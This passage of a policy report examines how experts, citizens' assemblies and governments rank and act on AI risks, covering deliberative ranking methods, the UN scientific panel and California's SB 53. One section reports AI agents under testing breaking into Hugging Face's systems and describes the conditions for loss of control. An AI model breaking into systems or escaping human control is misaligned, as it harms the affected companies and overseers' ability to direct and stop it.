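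EPA's *Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental*, a summary of research the agency funded, compares the groups of lay people to juries. The groups decide how much each kind of harm matters, while the experts supply the facts.

The fifth step is the least familiar, so here is an example with invented figures. Experts score three AI risks from 0 to 100 on deaths, money and unfairness, and a participant gives deaths 60% of the weight, money 10% and unfairness 30%.

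| Risk | Deaths | Money lost | Unfairness | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on hospitals | 100 | 50 | 20 | 71 |
| Faulty screening of welfare claims | 10 | 10 | 100 | 37 |
| Fraud with cloned voices | 0 | 100 | 30 | 19 |

The cyberattack's score is 0.6 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 71. If this participant had put voice fraud first in step 4, perhaps because a relative had lost money to it, the two rankings would conflict. The method uses this conflict to make people think again, and treats neither ranking as the correct one. The participant might decide that the relative's case had influenced them too much, that money should have a weight above 10%, or that the sheets leave out something important, such as the shame that victims feel.

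### What the trials found

*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) reports a test of the method on 22 health and safety risks to pupils at a fictitious school. The 218 participants were professional risk managers, although the method was designed for lay people. The rankings from the two procedures matched fairly well, and participants were highly satisfied with how their groups reached decisions and with the results.

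Individuals and groups also produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. In the example above, a participant who gives deaths 40%, money 20% and unfairness 40% gets scores of 58, 46 and 32, which puts the three risks in the same order. People can therefore agree on priorities without settling every difference in values.

Researchers later tried the method on environmental risks in China and the United Arab Emirates, and on threats to American homeland security. *Comparing Homeland Security Risks Using a Deliberative Risk Ranking Methodology* reports that hundreds of citizens, risk managers and policymakers have tested it. In the homeland security trial, 26 members of the public attended three workshops in Pittsburgh and Santa Monica in autumn 2012. They were paid $100 each and spent five to six hours ranking ten hazards, using sheets that covered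 17 attributes.

The table shows how closely participants agreed with each other before and after. A score of 1 means everyone gave the same ranking, and 0 means their rankings were unrelated.

| Trial | First ranking | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|
| School risks, risk managers | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Health and ecological risks | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Risks in China | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Homeland security, group 1 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
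| Homeland security, group 2 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Homeland security, group 3 | 0.15 | 0.54 |

Agreement rose every time, though the small rise in the second homeland security group could have been due to chance. People may have agreed more because they had learned the same facts, or because they gave in to the group. The homeland security participants said they learned something at every stage, and rated the openness of the discussion at 5.2 on a scale from 0 to 6. However, the group's ranking predicted their final private rankings nearly twice as strongly as their own first rankings did. A better test would give some people the same sheets and time to think, but no discussion.

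The participants ranked pandemic flu, hurricanes and earthquakes highest and anthrax and cyberattacks lowest, which is close to the order by expected deaths. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* compared the method with a nationally representative American survey and found that the method's rankings were better informed and showed less sign of bias. The workshop participants were volunteers, most of whom had answered online advertisements, so any difference may be partly due to who took part.

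Officials want to know more than the order of the risks. Susel, Lasley and colleagues (2016) explain in *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* that the Department of Homeland Security considered this kind of ranking when it compared threats at the country's borders. They objected that a ranking does not show how large the risks are, or how much larger one is than another. The Carnegie Mellon team had also argued, in EPA's *2000 Progress Report* (2000), that decision makers need more than a list. They need a "thick description" that explains where participants agreed and disagreed, and which risks are likely to cause trouble.

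### What would be hard about using it for AI

There seems to be no published trial of the method on AI risks. One obstacle is that the gravest risks have no past cases. Experts can estimate deaths from hurricanes using records of past hurricanes, but there is no record of AI systems escaping human control and killing people. The homeland security researchers had a similar problem with events that had never happened. They used estimates from models, or rough levels where they had too little data for a number. Sheets on AI could give the MIT panel's percentages, along with those of forecasters who disagree, as long as participants understood that these percentages are beliefs.

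Of the ten hazards ranked in the homeland security workshops, a terrorist nuclear explosion had the widest range of estimated consequences. One group ranked it first, another third and another sixth. Some participants argued that it was unlikely because only a state had ever used nuclear weapons, while others argued that weapons always spread eventually. Several more hours of discussion would probably not have settled this disagreement. Morgan and colleagues also found less agreement, and less consistency between the two ranking procedures, for a set of risks with high variance. The gravest AI risks are likely to have high variance too, so an honest ranking might put fraud, bias and job losses in a firm order but give loss of control a wide range of possible ranks.

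Overlapping categories, like those on the MIT list, are a more practical problem. Participants could count an AI-designed pathogen twice, or assume that it belongs under another heading. A list of 24 is also too long, because organisers usually limit a group to six to 14 risks to avoid confusion. The Carnegie Mellon team advised matching categories to the bodies that would manage the risks. For AI, that might mean one entry for the health ministry, covering pathogens, and another for the agency that protects computer networks. Risks that no agency manages, such as a race between developers, would still need a place on the list.

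Speed may be the hardest problem. The researchers reviewed more than 400 reports to write the sheets for the ten homeland security hazards, and sheets on AI could go out of date while the experts were still editing them. But the weights that participants give in step 5 are likely to last longer than the estimates, because they record the participants' values. In the example above, suppose better backup systems cut the cyberattack's score for deaths from 100 to 20. The participant's original weights would then give the cyberattack 23 points, and faulty screening would move into first place with 37. The organisers can work that out in minutes without calling participants back, although they should ask them from time to time whether they still agree with their weights.

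The method also gives experts a lot of control over the agenda, since they choose the risks and the attributes. If the sheets have no row for unfairness or emotional dependence on chatbots, participants can raise the subject in discussion, but it won't affect the calculated ranking. Organisers could reduce this problem as California did, by letting people without technical training comment before the analysts finish.

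### Bringing citizens to the experts

A quicker attempt to bring experts and citizens together took place in Britain in late 2023. Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data, used a lottery to recruit 11 people for the People's Panel on AI. They spent a week listening to speakers at the AI Fringe events and discussing what they heard with facilitators. They then presented recommendations to government, companies and researchers. One was to set up a global body to govern AI, with citizens taking part.

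The format was cheap and fast because the experts had already gathered for another purpose. For the same reason, the panel heard what the events' organisers had chosen to present, and the experts had no obligation to do new analysis in response to its questions. Eleven people can raise points that specialists have missed, but they are far too few to show what the British public thinks.

Connected by Data then held interviews and workshops in mid-2024 on how to bring citizens into global decisions about AI. The Living Library lists the five designs that came out of them:

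- citizens review AI summits and scientific reports
- an independent global assembly discusses AI
- people hold a series of dialogues around the world
- technology gathers and combines the views of large numbers of people
- organisers of assemblies on other subjects add AI to the agenda

Having citizens review scientific reports comes closest to the National Research Council's idea, if the scientists have to respond. The review should happen before a report is finished, because afterwards citizens can do little more than praise or criticize it. The International AI Safety Report, for example, could go to a panel chosen by lottery while it is still a draft. Panel members might ask why biological weapons get more coverage than welfare decisions. The scientists could then look for evidence on welfare decisions, or explain why there is none, before publication.

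### What a global assembly has managed

The best evidence that people from across the world can deliberate together comes from an assembly on food and climate, rather than AI. In early 2026, 105 people from more than 60 countries and territories took part in the Global Citizens' Assembly. According to Bürgerrat's *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026), an algorithm picked points on a world map in September 2025, giving more weight to populous regions and a little extra to those most threatened by climate change. Local organisations found possible members near each point, and the organisers selected the 105 from that group in January.

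The members met online, grouped by time zone, for 14 three-hour sessions between 17 January and 14 March. They were asked what changes, "if any", the world should make to how it grows, shares and eats food.

The assembly's 105 members agreed on 22 calls to action, each with at least 85% support, according to Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* (2026). One was for at least three-quarters of farm subsidies to reward sustainable methods instead of output. Support for protecting forests and phasing down industrial animal farming shifted by 29 percentage points during the discussions. The writer, Rich Wilson, mentions no control group, so some of the shift may have had other causes. He also insists that nobody engineered the result, but he works for the Iswe Foundation, which helped set up the assembly, so an outside evaluator would be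 better placed to judge.

Recruiting and running such a group is clearly feasible. It took about six months from the lottery to the last session, not counting the time to set up the organisation. Reema Patel and Wilson wrote in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (2025) that this setup was already under way in March 2025.

The assembly is weaker evidence about AI. A smallholder in Uganda knows things about failed harvests that a climate scientist does not, and Wilson credits this mixture of knowledge for much of the assembly's success. People who have lost a job to AI or had a benefit claim wrongly refused can contribute in the same way, but nobody has first-hand experience of a system that does not exist yet. The members also did not have to rank their 22 calls, and agreement would probably have been harder if only five could go forward.

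### Should a global assembly help to set the pace?

The argument over who should set priorities became more urgent in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Eleven days later, Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, replied in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that the companies cannot simply agree to slow down. Rival governments each fear that restraint will give the other side the lead, and American companies and officials use that fear to argue against binding rules at home.

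Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Each can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and will do so if they expect the others to leave. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that two rivals can slow down or race:

| Your choice | Your payoff if the rival slows down | Your payoff if the rival races |
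|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Slowing down is better when *p* is above two-thirds, so inspections that raise a government's confidence in its rival from 50% to 80% would change its choice. But if a lead over a rival that slows down is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is better whatever the value of *p*, and trust alone does not solve this prisoner's dilemma.

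Landemore and Tang think the real payoffs are like those of a stag hunt, because a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone. The first reactions were not encouraging. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), an opinion piece by the European citizens' movement Eumans, reports that President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated and that China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering. Both governments may prefer the lead or doubt the danger. Either would make assurance less useful, though new evidence could change their view of the danger.

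In a stag hunt, the players need a way to check on each other and a witness they all trust. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access, but Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own thresholds cannot reassure a rival government. They want a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both companies and governments.

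An assembly like the one on food could probably discuss which dangers would justify a slowdown, and what people in poorer countries would lose if useful models arrived later. But its members would have to rely on evaluators to find out whether a company was secretly training a larger model, so governments would still have to trust the evaluators. The Chinese and US governments would also have to believe that members from the other country could speak freely. The food assembly did not depend on such trust, because it was not checking whether anyone kept a promise.

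Time is another difficulty. On the food assembly's schedule, an AI assembly with a lottery in early 2027 would finish that summer. In 2023, Landemore, Sorota and Tang argued in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* for using lotteries to give the public a role in governing AI. Landemore has since suggested starting with the faster online consultation, which AI companies would run among their own users. Landemore accepts that those users may not be representative and that AI models have narrower values than humanity does. The plan is also hard to reconcile with an assembly independent of the companies, because their models would write the draft that the assembly starts from.

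An early assembly could also lock in the wrong priorities. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical world assembly on climate in the early 1970s. Its members might have put air pollution first and left climate change for later, and governments could have cited that ranking for decades. The obvious protection is to set a date for revisiting the priorities, though funding that review is harder than promising it.

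### Local assemblies

A group of 105 people has one member for roughly every 78 million people on Earth. The Knight First Amendment Institute calls such groups "lossy representations" of the public, borrowing a computing term for compressed files that omit some of the original. The Citizens' Track, a campaign for public participation in AI governance, wants to capture the public's views in more detail. Wilson and three others wrote its July 2026 white paper, which Davies summarises in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*. Under the proposal, people would hold assemblies in their own communities, and the organisers of international talks, including the UN's new dialogue on AI, would create "docking points" where negotiators hear the results and respond to them. The campaign also wants global deliberation, so it does not oppose an assembly like Landemore and Tang's.

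The food assembly ran alongside local assemblies that communities organised themselves, so the structure is possible. Comparing the results is harder, because a village in India might discuss jobs while a district of Berlin discusses deepfakes, and nobody could combine their answers into a ranking. A shared set of questions would help, but whoever wrote them would control the agenda of every assembly. In September 2026 the campaign was still running workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies, according to Citizens' Track on AI.

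The docking points also depend on people who have shown little interest so far. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* reports that when the UN Security Council discussed AI that month, the outside speakers were heads of technology companies and Yoshua Bengio, with nobody from civil society.

Stefaan Verhulst, curator of The Living Library, and Claudia Chwalisz, founder of DemocracyNext, argue for local engagement instead of a single global process. Local members can question the officials who run a system and later see whether anything changed. Chwalisz studied one such body, the Paris Citizens' Assembly, for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. Its 100 members, chosen by lottery, wrote a bill on homelessness that the city council adopted in 2024. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* suggests that making room for discussion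 may slow decisions just enough to make them safer and more legitimate.

A city can decide whether its welfare office should use an algorithm, and its residents may know better than any global body how the office treats people. But the city can't control how fast a company in another country trains its next model. Local engagement is therefore a good way to rank the risks of AI systems that a city or region uses, though it is a poor substitute for international agreement on risks that cross borders. The food assembly shows that international discussion can work, which weakens the case for keeping all engagement local.

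### A council that chooses the rules

Frazier would give citizens a narrower job but more power. The proposed council of 100 Americans would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values and rules an AI model should follow. AI companies and research groups could submit drafts, as could members of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would check each draft for gaps and undue risks. Companies that wanted federal contracts would then have to train their models to follow one of the three constitutions.

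This proposal comes closest of the current ones to working in rounds. Experts vet the drafts, citizens choose among them, and the Center tests how models trained on each document behave. If the models' capabilities outgrow the rules, the Center can call the council back and suggest amendments. The council would also have practical leverage over companies, which the food assembly lacked because no contracts back its 22 calls.

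But the council could only pick from complete documents. Suppose one draft has the strongest protection against helping hackers and another has the strongest protection for children. Members could select both, but each company would only have to follow one, so no model would need both protections unless somebody submitted a draft with both. Companies would probably write many of the drafts, and could follow whichever of the three winning drafts was easiest for them to meet. Letting members ask for changes before the vote would help, and the food assembly's members wrote their own proposals in 42 hours.

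A constitution also covers only how a model behaves. It can include a rule against writing malware, but it can't be used to decide how much to spend on retraining workers or whether a company should build a more powerful model. The council would therefore set priorities only among the risks that a model's own rules can reduce, and leave other risks to others.

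## What have governments done with the findings of expert panels?

Governments have used expert panels on AI mainly to design new institutions and reporting rules. There is much less evidence that a panel has changed which risks a government puts first, partly because most official panels don't rank risks.

### How to tell whether a finding made a difference

A government can use a panel's finding in three ways, which researchers call instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use.

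| Kind of use | What happens | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | The finding changes a decision | Drafts or budgets change after the finding and in line with it |
| Conceptual | The finding changes how officials see the problem | The panel's terms, categories or questions turn up in later official documents |
| Symbolic | Officials cite the finding for a decision they had already made | Earlier documents contain the same decision, and officials ignore findings that don't suit them |

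Suppose a ministry starts planning a cybercrime unit in January, with a budget of £20 million. In March a panel ranks cyberattacks as the worst AI risk, and in April the minister announces the unit and cites the panel. The citation is symbolic because the ministry was already planning the unit in January. If the budget had grown to £40 million by April, the panel's finding might explain the increase, unless something else, such as a major attack, happened in the same weeks.

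Whether a government cites a panel therefore proves little by itself about the panel's influence. The sociologist Carol Weiss argued in 1979 that research probably reaches policy most often as ideas that spread slowly among officials, who may not remember the source.

### How a UN recommendation became a scientific panel

On 19 September 2024 the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, which recommended an international scientific panel on AI and regular talks between governments. World leaders promised both three days later in the Global Digital Compact. Diplomats then spent almost a year working out the details, and the UN General Assembly adopted them without a vote on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025).

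The advisory body's interim report probably helped turn the old idea of an international AI panel into a UN plan, though governments might have reached a similar plan without it. The report called for regular expert assessments of AI in December 2023, before drafts of the Compact began to include a scientific panel in the spring of 2024. But Canada and France had proposed an international panel on AI as early as 2018, and the resolution refers to the Compact and several earlier resolutions, but not to the advisory body. Minkara, in an article for the UN's information centre in Washington, makes a stronger claim than these documents support, calling the panel the "direct product" of a recommendation by the advisory body.

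Governments also scaled back the plan. The advisory body wanted talks twice a year and a global fund to help poorer countries build their AI capacity. The resolution provides for one meeting a year, lasting up to two days, and does not create a fund.

Governments set up the panel that the experts had recommended but did not adopt the experts' priorities. The resolution limits both the panel and the talks to non-military AI, although the use of AI by states in armed conflict was the second most common worry in the advisory body's own poll of experts. Other UN talks deal with autonomous weapons, but the panel cannot weigh military AI against fraud or job losses.

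The UN Secretary-General's office chose 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. No more than two could have the same nationality or employer. The General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, although two of the 40 members are American.

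### What Geneva did with the panel's first report

The panel first met in March and published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. The report says that AI's capabilities are growing faster than the ability to manage its risks. It warns that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, that a few companies and countries dominate AI development, and that chatbots that flatter their users have contributed to severe mental health incidents. It also covers opportunities, such as earlier detection of breast cancer. It does not rank the risks or recommend policies.

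Governments discussed the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. In the six months before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions on what it should cover. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop and govern AI themselves) first, while most other groups put safety first.

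The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which the meeting's co-chairs saw agreement emerging:

- AI's promise for development, if countries build capacity as well as gaining access
- the need to narrow the gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills
- the protection of human rights, and of children in particular
- the need for international cooperation

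The co-chairs' list does not include keeping control of AI systems, although safe and trustworthy AI was one of the meeting's four themes. The list is closer to what governments had already said they wanted than to the panel's gravest warnings. China, for instance, had asked the panel in February to treat capacity-building as a core issue. But the panel also wrote at length about the gap between countries, so the list doesn't show that governments ignored the panel.

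There are some signs of conceptual use. On 23 July, policy specialists discussed the summer's summits at a private meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise. Several thought the panel's report had given the UN a diagnosis that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. Others found the Geneva discussion abstract. The summary doesn't name the speakers, so it's unclear how many were officials.

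Governments may set priorities more openly next year. The resolution requires the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, to hold talks between governments to agree on "priority areas" for international AI governance. The panel plans to publish its first full report in time for that meeting. If the draft priorities change after the report appears, that will be better evidence of its influence than anything from Geneva.

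### A brief about a real incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The panel responded on 21 September with its first thematic brief, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (2026). It defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Researchers had long warned that this could happen when an AI system has a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it to. The panel found all three conditions in this incident. It did not predict a severe loss of control, nor did it treat uncertainty as a sign that these systems will stay controllable.

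On the same day, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The UN Secretary-General praised the brief and the declaration together. The brief is unlikely to have led to the declaration, because governments rarely agree on a joint text within hours. News of the incident may have influenced both.

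Two days later Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's co-chairs, called on the UN Security Council to support a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also called for incident reporting. Governments at the meeting disagreed about what to do. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that France wanted an international framework and China wanted stronger regulation, while the United States opposed a global regulator.

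### Who relies on the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN panel and has a narrower subject, general-purpose AI. Britain commissioned it after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and asked Bengio to chair it. More than 30 countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominate its advisers, who comment on drafts. A separate group of researchers writes the report and has the final say over its content.

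The second full edition came out in February 2026. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how people can manage them, and it sorts the risks into three groups:

- misuse: crime and fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons
- malfunctions: unreliable systems and loss of control
- systemic risks: effects on jobs and on people's autonomy

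The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright, environmental harm and the concentration of the AI market. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the work of the UN panel. It did not conclude that the other risks had shrunk, but an official who reads only this edition could easily get that impression, because leaving a risk out has much the same effect as ranking it low.

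Officials seem to have used the report mostly for its categories. Participants in the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe said that the report's three groups of risks appear in Chinese AI law and influence how people in China track those risks. They also said that California's rules on reporting AI incidents draw on the report. The UN panel cites the 2026 edition. These are all examples of conceptual use. The evidence for the Chinese case is thin because the meeting's summary doesn't name a law and others use similar categories.

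The report had less visible effect on the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Governments had asked for this summary of the risks, and the first edition came out 12 days before the summit so that they could use it there. But the summit concentrated on investment, access and sustainability, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its closing statement.

### How California's experts influenced a law

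California is the clearest case of a law using a panel's advice. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and asked a group of experts to advise on better rules. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, led the group. It published a draft in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. The report recommended principles for policy but took no position on any particular bill.

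Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, had introduced a smaller bill, SB 53. As it stood in early 2025, the bill would protect whistleblowers at AI companies and start planning for a public computing cluster. In July, after the experts' final report, Wiener added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

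| Subject | What the experts recommended | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Disclose safety and security practices, testing, sources of data and effects after release | Large developers publish a safety framework, and every new frontier model needs a public report; nothing on sources of data |
| Outside testing | Independent assessment, with legal protection for outside researchers | Large developers disclose how far outsiders took part; no compulsory testing or protection for researchers |
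| Incidents | A reporting system that starts with narrow criteria | Developers report four kinds of critical incident to the state, normally within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Protection that can go beyond reports of illegal acts | Protects staff who work on these risks and report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act |
| Who must comply | Thresholds that suit the purpose and that officials can update | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million; yearly review of the definitions |

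The bill changed after the report and mostly in line with it, which suggests instrumental use. The state legislature also mentions the working group in the act's opening findings. But SB 1047 had already included safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and yearly outside audits, so Wiener did not need the experts to suggest them. Their report may have mattered more to Newsom, who could now sign transparency rules backed by experts he had chosen.

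The law follows the report least closely on outside testing. It relies more on trust than on verification, although the experts had summed up their approach as "trust but verify". A draft of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the clause before the final vote.

SB 53 also sets priorities, though nobody presented it as a ranking. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve an AI system helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Job losses and false information don't count, however large the harm, although California deals with some of these in other laws.

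SB 53 and the MIT panel use "catastrophic" for very different amounts of harm. On the panel's scale, 51 casualties would count as "substantial" and a loss of $1 billion as "severe", both below "catastrophic". An official who quoted the panel's figures for catastrophe in a debate about SB 53 would therefore be using the wrong numbers.

The law's influence has begun to spread. Participants at the July meeting said that California and New York had coordinated their definitions of AI incidents, since states' reports are hard to compare if each state counts different events.

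### Why official panels seldom rank risks or recommend policies

The UN panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". At the launch of its report, journalists asked several times why it made no recommendations. According to a United Nations transcript of the briefing, Bengio said that truth and preferences are different, and that mixing them distorts the truth. He cited the political wrangling over summaries by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments. His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said that staying out of policy makes the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

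This is close to the National Research Council's 1983 advice to keep risk assessment separate from decisions about managing risks. A ranking would go against that advice because it requires value judgements, and the 40 members have no mandate to make those for 193 countries.

The evidence would often be too weak for a panel to compare and rank the risks anyway. The UN panel could not reach a clear conclusion about AI's overall effect on jobs. It found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that researchers still know little about how likely an intentional pandemic is. There is no agreed standard way to measure AI's environmental effects over its whole life cycle, from chip-making to waste.

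Refusing to make recommendations has drawbacks too. At the launch, a reporter from the news agency AFP pointed out that climate scientists had spent decades describing their problem without enough result. Bengio replied that the UN had given the political job to the Global Dialogue, and that scientists can still campaign as individuals. An unranked list also lets each government pick the risks that suit its existing plans, which makes it easier to use the findings symbolically.

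In an October 2026 letter, Bengio and about 400 other scientists called for an international body to set rules for containing advanced AI systems with hacking skills, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Using a separate letter keeps the proposal out of the panel's own text, but a government that dislikes the letter may not separate Bengio's campaigning from his role as co-chair.

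The panel also sets some priorities, even if it doesn't intend to, by covering "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks instead of all of them. Some passages come close to advice. For example, the panel calls a UN platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between companies, governments and scientists. Some readers may find this unsurprising because the UN created the panel.

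The panel is also not fully separate from governments' input. Its co-chairs can meet the General Assembly up to twice a year to hear governments' views, and the panel has promised to take the results of the Dialogue into account. This allows the exchange between analysis and deliberation that the National Research Council recommended in 1996, as long as governments only ask questions and don't edit the panel's answers.

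### Expert scores in national risk registers

It is unclear whether any government has used the MIT ranking, which came out only in June 2026. The UN scientific panel cites MIT's AI Risk Repository, the source of the ranking's 24 risks, but that does not show that a government has used the scores.

Governments do score other dangers in national risk registers, which list emergencies that a country should prepare for, such as floods, pandemics and power cuts. For Britain's 2023 register, officials and experts took a reasonable worst case for each acute risk and scored its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. They classed AI as a "chronic" risk, one that develops over a long time, and did not score it. In 2025 the government moved chronic risks to a separate document.

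The MIT figures would not fit easily into such a register. In the British scheme, a likelihood score of 4 covers 5% to 25%, and any event that kills more than 1,000 people gets the top score for deaths. All 18 risks that the MIT panel gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 would fall in the same square of the grid, so the register would show that they are serious but not which to deal with first.

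Each entry in a register also has to describe a specific event that officials can plan for. "Power centralisation" and "competitive dynamics" are slow changes that make many events more likely, and emergency services cannot rehearse for them. Officials could instead account for AI in existing entries, for instance by asking experts how much it raises the chance of a cyberattack on hospitals. This would use expert scores without a separate AI ranking, but it would miss risks that have no entry.

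### Who influences the panels?

Critics worry that industry, governments or one group of researchers could have too much influence over a panel. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, notes that four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. A week after the panel's preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had named its donors but not said how much each gave or on what terms. The donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry.

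The UN's rules address part of this objection. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and keep their disclosures up to date, and members promise not to take instructions from governments or anyone else. But Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations for individual members, though they said they had no evidence of capture and did not doubt the members' integrity. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, so publication is practical.

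Industry can also influence a panel through the evidence the panel uses. The panel warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, but Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel itself relies heavily on developers' figures for what AI can do. This is hard to avoid while companies hold most of the data. Ressa said at the launch that independent researchers need access to that data.

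The complaint about a single school of thought is about which subjects the report covers. Tucker and colleagues argue that it gives advanced AI and catastrophic risk much more space than the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this matches the research interests of some prominent members. Bengio's role in both international reports adds to the concern. Ressa, however, called the text "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 scientists who have to agree on it are drawn towards the centre.

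Both accounts could be right. The need for consensus makes it hard for a few members to insert an extreme claim, but it doesn't explain why one subject gets ten pages and another gets two. It also hides disagreement. The panel's mandate includes documenting disputes among scientists, but the report contains only a note that no member has to endorse every point. In February, Britain asked the members to publish their rules for writing reports and handling differences of opinion. In July, Tucker and colleagues were still asking for those rules, including an account of how the panel selects its priorities.

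One of those critics, Virginia Dignum, served on the advisory body that recommended the panel. The critics also asked whether governments could alter the panel's findings, as they can with the IPCC's summaries, which they approve line by line. In September, the panel announced that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

During the negotiations, the developing countries' bloc asked for governments to have a way to guide the panel's administration and a larger part in nominating experts, but rich countries strongly opposed any such channel, according to Oweke, who represented the bloc in UN talks on AI. Supporters of the bloc could argue that most poor countries have few AI researchers, so only their governments can speak for them. The danger is that powerful governments would use the same channel. The compromise was regional balance among the panel's members, who come from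 37 countries.

Even when a panel is balanced, the people who speak for it may not be. IPS Journal noted that, apart from governments' own representatives, no woman and nobody from the global South addressed the Security Council in September. Inviting Ressa, a woman from the Philippines, would have met both objections. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the campaigners, academics and others who met in Geneva straight after the Dialogue also wanted more than symbolic inclusion.

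### Can a panel keep up with AI?

The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete each cycle of reports. The UN's AI panel wrote its preliminary report in about a month and a half, and Ressa said at the launch that its figures, which ran to May, already felt old. The International AI Safety Report has also dated quickly. Its first edition covered evidence up to early December 2024, and about two weeks later OpenAI announced much better test results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a note about those results at the front of the report.

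Both groups now publish shorter papers between their main reports. The International AI Safety Report had two updates in autumn 2025, and the UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident came out about two months after the incident ended. The panel plans other briefs on children's safety, the environment and whether existing rules work. Oweke points out that thematic briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, so governments get them sooner but with less assurance that they are right.

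## What have governments done with citizens' recommendations on AI?

Citizens' recommendations on AI have had even less visible effect on governments than experts' findings have. Taiwan passed a law that resembles what people at its 2024 assembly reportedly asked for, but the government had already planned much of it. Belgium's panel presented its conclusions four days after the EU finished its main AI law. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee has twice called for an assembly, but the government has not set one up.

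A government that promised nothing can ignore citizens' recommendations without embarrassment. One that promised to reply has to give reasons for refusing them, and one that promised to act has to do so or openly break its word.

| Assembly | What the government promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, AI, 2024 | The results would inform policy | Speeches of thanks, no known decision |
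| Taiwan, AI, 2024 | The results would be a reference for policy | A meeting with companies, and a law already largely planned |
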